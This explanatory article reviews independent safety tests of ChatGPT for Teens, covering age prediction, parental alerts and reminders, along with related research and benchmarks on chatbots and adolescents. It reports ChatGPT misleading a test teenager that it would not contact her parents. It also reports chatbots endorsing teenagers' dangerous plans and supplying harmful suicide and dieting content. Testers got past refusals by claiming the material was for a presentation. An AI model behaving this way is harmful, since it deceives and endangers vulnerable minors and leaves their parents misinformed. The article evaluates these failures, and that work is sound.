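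OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately combines several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, the user gets extra content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. Testers saw no sign of added protections, but a filter could have been active without any of their messages triggering it.

Seven days of testing can't show that the system would never have moved the accounts. The testers were also adults, and may have given that away by, for example, sending prompts during school hours, when a real 13-year-old would usually be in class. A better trial would run for at least a month and, with parents' consent, use accounts that real teenagers had opened with false ages.

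The trial showed that a user who says she is 13 can spend at least a week in the adult version, and OpenAI confirmed in its reply that the system works this way. The delay is hard to reconcile with the company's promise to apply the under-18 rules when it is unsure of a user's age. If someone repeatedly says she is 13 and asks for help with middle-school homework, the likelihood that she is a minor must be well above any sensible cut-off for applying those rules. If she is an adult, such as a novelist or a teacher trying out the product, she could prove her age.

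### Waiting for an alert

To test parental alerts, the Institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers aged 13 to 17. One had suicidal thoughts, one had been harming herself, and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. In all of them the teenager described her situation openly from the first few messages, but no parent received an alert.

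Alerts did arrive during the Institute's main tests, which ran for weeks on older accounts. There were four in all.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent from the account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first serious disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework might not trigger an alert the first time she mentions wanting to die.

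OpenAI's main objection, which its spokesperson Eric Porterfield gave to NPR, is that linking two accounts takes several hours and the testers didn't wait long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). According to a company representative in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the delay happens once, while OpenAI checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or to someone dangerous. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour when the accounts are already linked.

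When the Institute rechecked its accounts, it found that testers had linked some for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI said were necessary, and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion because the accounts linked for longer had produced no alerts either. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of those accounts there were, which the Institute doesn't say. If each account had one such conversation and the system caught half of them, it would miss all of them on three accounts 12.5% of the time, but on ten accounts 0.1% of the time.

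The linking delay could also explain the Institute's pattern. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had also been linked for weeks. To separate these explanations, testers could link new accounts, use them only for homework for a week, and then disclose a crisis.

Two alerts for 450 prompts is not as bad as it looks, because a parent needs to hear about a crisis but not about every message in it. The two alerts sent after the launch covered both of the dangers involved, self-harm and disordered eating, but they didn't show when the conversations had taken place and weren't repeated as the conversations continued. The two alerts sent before the launch came hours or days late. The account was old enough that a linking delay probably doesn't explain the three-day wait.

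OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after reviewing the assessment. Before then, a mother who linked the accounts because she was worried about her daughter that night would not have known that the alerts weren't working yet. Her daughter could be misled too. In one test with alerts turned on, ChatGPT told the teenager that it would not contact her parents. That might encourage her to keep talking, but OpenAI might contact them. OpenAI's own principles for minors call for openness about what minors can expect.

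Some mental-health apps designed for teenagers respond much faster. The Institute reports that when its testers disclosed similar things to these apps, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. Such calls are feasible for an app with few users but would be hard to make for a product with over a billion.

The wellbeing reminders were also rare. Testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split into several chats, probably because the reminders depend on the length of a single chat.

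### What the dispute leaves standing

OpenAI said that it welcomes independent evaluation but that the tests don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company says that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. This is a serious objection to the trial of alerts, but it doesn't apply to the missing hotlines, the friend-like language or the adult-registered accounts, because none of these depends on a link to a parent.

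The testers and OpenAI disagree partly about what a safeguard is for. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but testers could leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from their message. The Institute counted this as a failure. OpenAI told Axios that it had consulted education experts and teenagers and had made the feature flexible on purpose. Even if the feature works as designed, it can mislead a parent who thinks their child can't leave the mode. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media makes a similar point about the whole launch, saying parents would gather from the announcement that ChatGPT will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like a friend and won't simply do the homework.

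The Youth AI Safety Institute is partly funded by technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* names Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the Institute's funders. The Institute says that it alone controls its standards and results. The OpenAI Foundation's money could have softened the report on ChatGPT, though the report was harsh. Anthropic's money could have made it harsher, since the company competes with OpenAI and Common Sense Media has rated Anthropic's chatbot Claude only a "moderate risk". There is no evidence that either happened, but readers have reason to rely more on the Institute's counts than on its overall rating, which takes more judgement.

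### Earlier tests with invented teenagers

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and got harmful material within minutes. They also sent prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse repeatedly through OpenAI's programming interface. According to Commbox's *Fake friend*, they judged 638 of 1,200 answers (53%) harmful, and 297 of the harmful answers included suggestions for continuing the conversation. Altiorem's *Fake friend* adds that the rate of harmful answers was highest for eating disorders, at 66%.

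The 53% is a poor estimate of what a 13-year-old would have seen in ChatGPT. The programming interface leaves out some of the consumer product's safeguards, and the researchers chose prompts on dangerous subjects. They also got past some refusals by saying the material was for a presentation. That tactic is fair because a teenager could easily think of it, but the result measures how well the safeguards withstood a user trying to get around them.

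The group repeated the exercise on 16 September 2025 with GPT-5 and an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. ChatGPT again produced harmful material about suicide and dieting, usually with a warning. The researchers then reported the 20 worst answers through OpenAI's form for European users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, with no indication of which report it was about. OpenAI may have acted on the others without replying, but a child who had made the reports could not have known.

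Companion and therapy chatbots also did badly. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, psychiatrist Andrew Clark of Boston University posed as three fictional teenagers, and the chatbots endorsed their proposals almost a third of the time (19 of 60). The 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* gives dropping out of school and dating an older teacher as examples. In one of Clark's cases, a girl wrote of wanting to join her AI friends "in eternity", which hints at suicide. Endorsing such plans is a dangerous form of social sycophancy. Ten chatbots and three characters are too few to rank products, and the teenagers may share Clark's habits of phrasing because he invented them.

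In 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared how general chatbots and companion chatbots responded to simulated messages from adolescents in a health crisis. The companion chatbots responded appropriately less often. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes two such studies, which used simulated messages about suicide and sexual assault. Companion chatbots have instructions to stay in character, which may explain some of the difference, because staying in character makes it harder to give a hotline number.

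Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that by November 2025 the general chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but their performance fell sharply in longer conversations. The full assessment, Common Sense Media (2025), calls one common failure "missed breadcrumbs". The chatbots overlooked scattered signs of a crisis, were distracted by side issues and offered medical explanations for psychiatric emergencies.

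The methods differ too much to measure progress exactly, but the main complaint changed. In 2025 outsiders complained mainly about dangerous material that ChatGPT supplied, while in October 2026 the Institute complained mainly about help that ChatGPT left out. This is probably a real improvement, because a change as large as the reports describe is hard to explain by method alone.

### Benchmarks for young users

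Academic researchers have begun to build fixed tests that anyone can repeat. *CR4T* (2026), which proposes rewriting unsuitable answers for adolescents, cites early ones such as Safe-Child-LLM and MinorBench. Benchmarks from 2026 put more weight on who is asking and how a conversation develops.

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested how much a model's answers improve when the prompt indicates that the user is a child. Their benchmark, KIDBench, covers ages 7 to 11 and ten categories of question. They asked the questions in three ways: with no sign of the user's age, with wording that suggested a child, and with an explicit statement of age. A second model graded each answer from 1 to 5, using a guide based on developmental psychology.

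Wording that suggested the user was a child raised scores by 8.6 to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4%. Models therefore serve children less well than they could until someone tells them the user's age, which makes slow age prediction more harmful. The Institute's finding that accounts aged 13 and 17 got the same answers is consistent with this, because a model may distinguish a child from an adult without distinguishing a younger teenager from an older one. When another model played the child over several turns, quality fell by as much as 0.959 points.

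Arif and colleagues also found that safety varied between languages and countries. Most of the other tests in English took place in the United States, as did all of the Institute's. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced QH-Bench, a Chinese-language test built around situations that Chinese teenagers might face. The researchers tested 13 models that anyone can download and found that they shared a weakness in situations involving offline contact with someone.

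QH-Bench also includes long conversations in which the user builds a relationship with the chatbot and then appeals to its loyalty or asks it to keep a secret, as a teenager might after weeks of happy chats. GLM-4-32B had the best overall score in the multi-turn part of the test but got a negative score in 60% of these conversations, so a good average across many subjects can hide failures in the conversations where agreement is most dangerous.

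*CAREBench* (2026) measures something similar to what the Institute measured. Each prompt involves a risk to a child, which the user may not state outright. The user may be a vulnerable child or an adult who means to harm one. To pass, an answer must recognise the risk and then refuse, calm the situation or direct the user elsewhere. An answer fails if it accepts a user's disclosure that they are suicidal without referring them to help, even if it contains nothing forbidden. Every leading model tested had serious gaps.

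Two teenagers can send the same messages but differ in age, mood, family life or how easily others influence them. *SaplingGuard* (2026) found that information about the user also helped a safety system protect them. As with age prediction, this reduces privacy, since the product must first collect that information.

### How a model can score 0.98 and still fail

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.987 on self-harm under its rules for under-18s, while the Institute found that ChatGPT missed the Institute's standard on the same subject. Both results can be true because OpenAI counts answers that break a policy, and the Institute counted answers that left out help the psychiatrists thought necessary.

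| Answer | Number | Breaks the content policy | Names a crisis or medical resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives dangerous information | 1 | Yes | No |
| Gives dangerous information and a hotline | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Offers kind words only | 11 | No | No |
| Offers kind words and a hotline or doctor | 87 | No | Yes |

These invented answers would earn a not_unsafe score of 0.98, and 88% of them would name a resource, the same rate the Institute found in its tests on suicide and self-harm. Most of the difference comes from the 11 teenagers who got only kind words, because OpenAI's score counts those answers as safe while the Institute counts them as failing to name a resource.

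Neither measure is enough by itself. A chatbot that ended every answer with a hotline would score perfectly on the Institute's referral measure even if the rest of the answer was dangerous, so the Institute also had experts judge quality. A developer could run one test and publish both how often answers contained something they shouldn't and how often they contained the referral that clinicians had called for in advance.

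The choice of prompts also affects the results, and the outside test doesn't always produce worse ones than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's lowest score for under-18s was on eating disorders, where GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in about 19% of answers. The Institute, by contrast, found that ChatGPT generally refused to write restrictive eating plans and often answered such prompts well. OpenAI deliberately uses hard prompts, so its test may be harder. ChatGPT's filters and teen setting may also have blocked answers that the model alone would have given.

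OpenAI and the Institute probably disagree about what counts as a fault when it comes to emotional reliance. Sol scored 0.921 for under-18s on OpenAI's test, but the Institute called the risk of emotional dependence "pervasive". If a chatbot names a favourite colour and invites a teenager to drop by whenever she likes, its answer may pass a policy aimed at possessive or exclusive language. The Institute reads the same answer as the start of a friendship with a machine. To resolve this, someone would have to find out which kinds of language lead teenagers to depend on a chatbot, which counting more answers won't show.

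### What an invented teenager can show

A single test conversation can prove that a failure is possible, such as ChatGPT deleting a disclosure of psychotic symptoms because the user claims to have been joking. Rates are harder to apply to real users. The Institute's 23% figure for hotlines is an average over prompts that experts chose, and the average for real teenagers depends on what they write about and how often.

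The testers wrote directly, so their messages were probably easier to recognise than those of many real teenagers, who hint or change the subject. In that respect, the missed alerts are more troubling than if the messages had been subtle. But direct statements may also be so unusual that a system tuned to real traffic classifies a new account full of them as suspicious. Only OpenAI could say whether this happens.

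New accounts are useful for testing because earlier use doesn't affect the answers, but few regular users have one. ChatGPT may have stored details about an established user's interests, earlier moods and family. Tests on new accounts would not show whether this memory makes the answers more agreeable, or whether the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May make them more careful.

Testers' scoring method can also exaggerate a conversation's faults. The Institute scored each answer separately, even though its prompts on a subject often formed a sequence. If ChatGPT named a hotline in its second answer and didn't repeat it in the third, the third counted as an answer without one. The share of conversations in which the teenager never saw a hotline would be more informative. The Institute also didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed, which matters mainly for judging whether an answer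 sounds like a friend rather than for checking whether it contains a phone number.

Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* acknowledges that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product". The organisation's testers couldn't find out whether a girl who read the advice to talk to her mother would have followed it. If 94% of answers recommend talking to a trusted adult but few teenagers do so, the improvement the Institute found after the launch does little to help them.

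Developers have records that could answer some of these questions. The Institute asked OpenAI to share data and give independent evaluators access before and after each release. With suitable privacy protections, researchers could randomly sample teenagers' real conversations, ask clinicians which ones called for a referral, and count how many of those included one. They could also check whether the teenagers later wrote that they had told someone.
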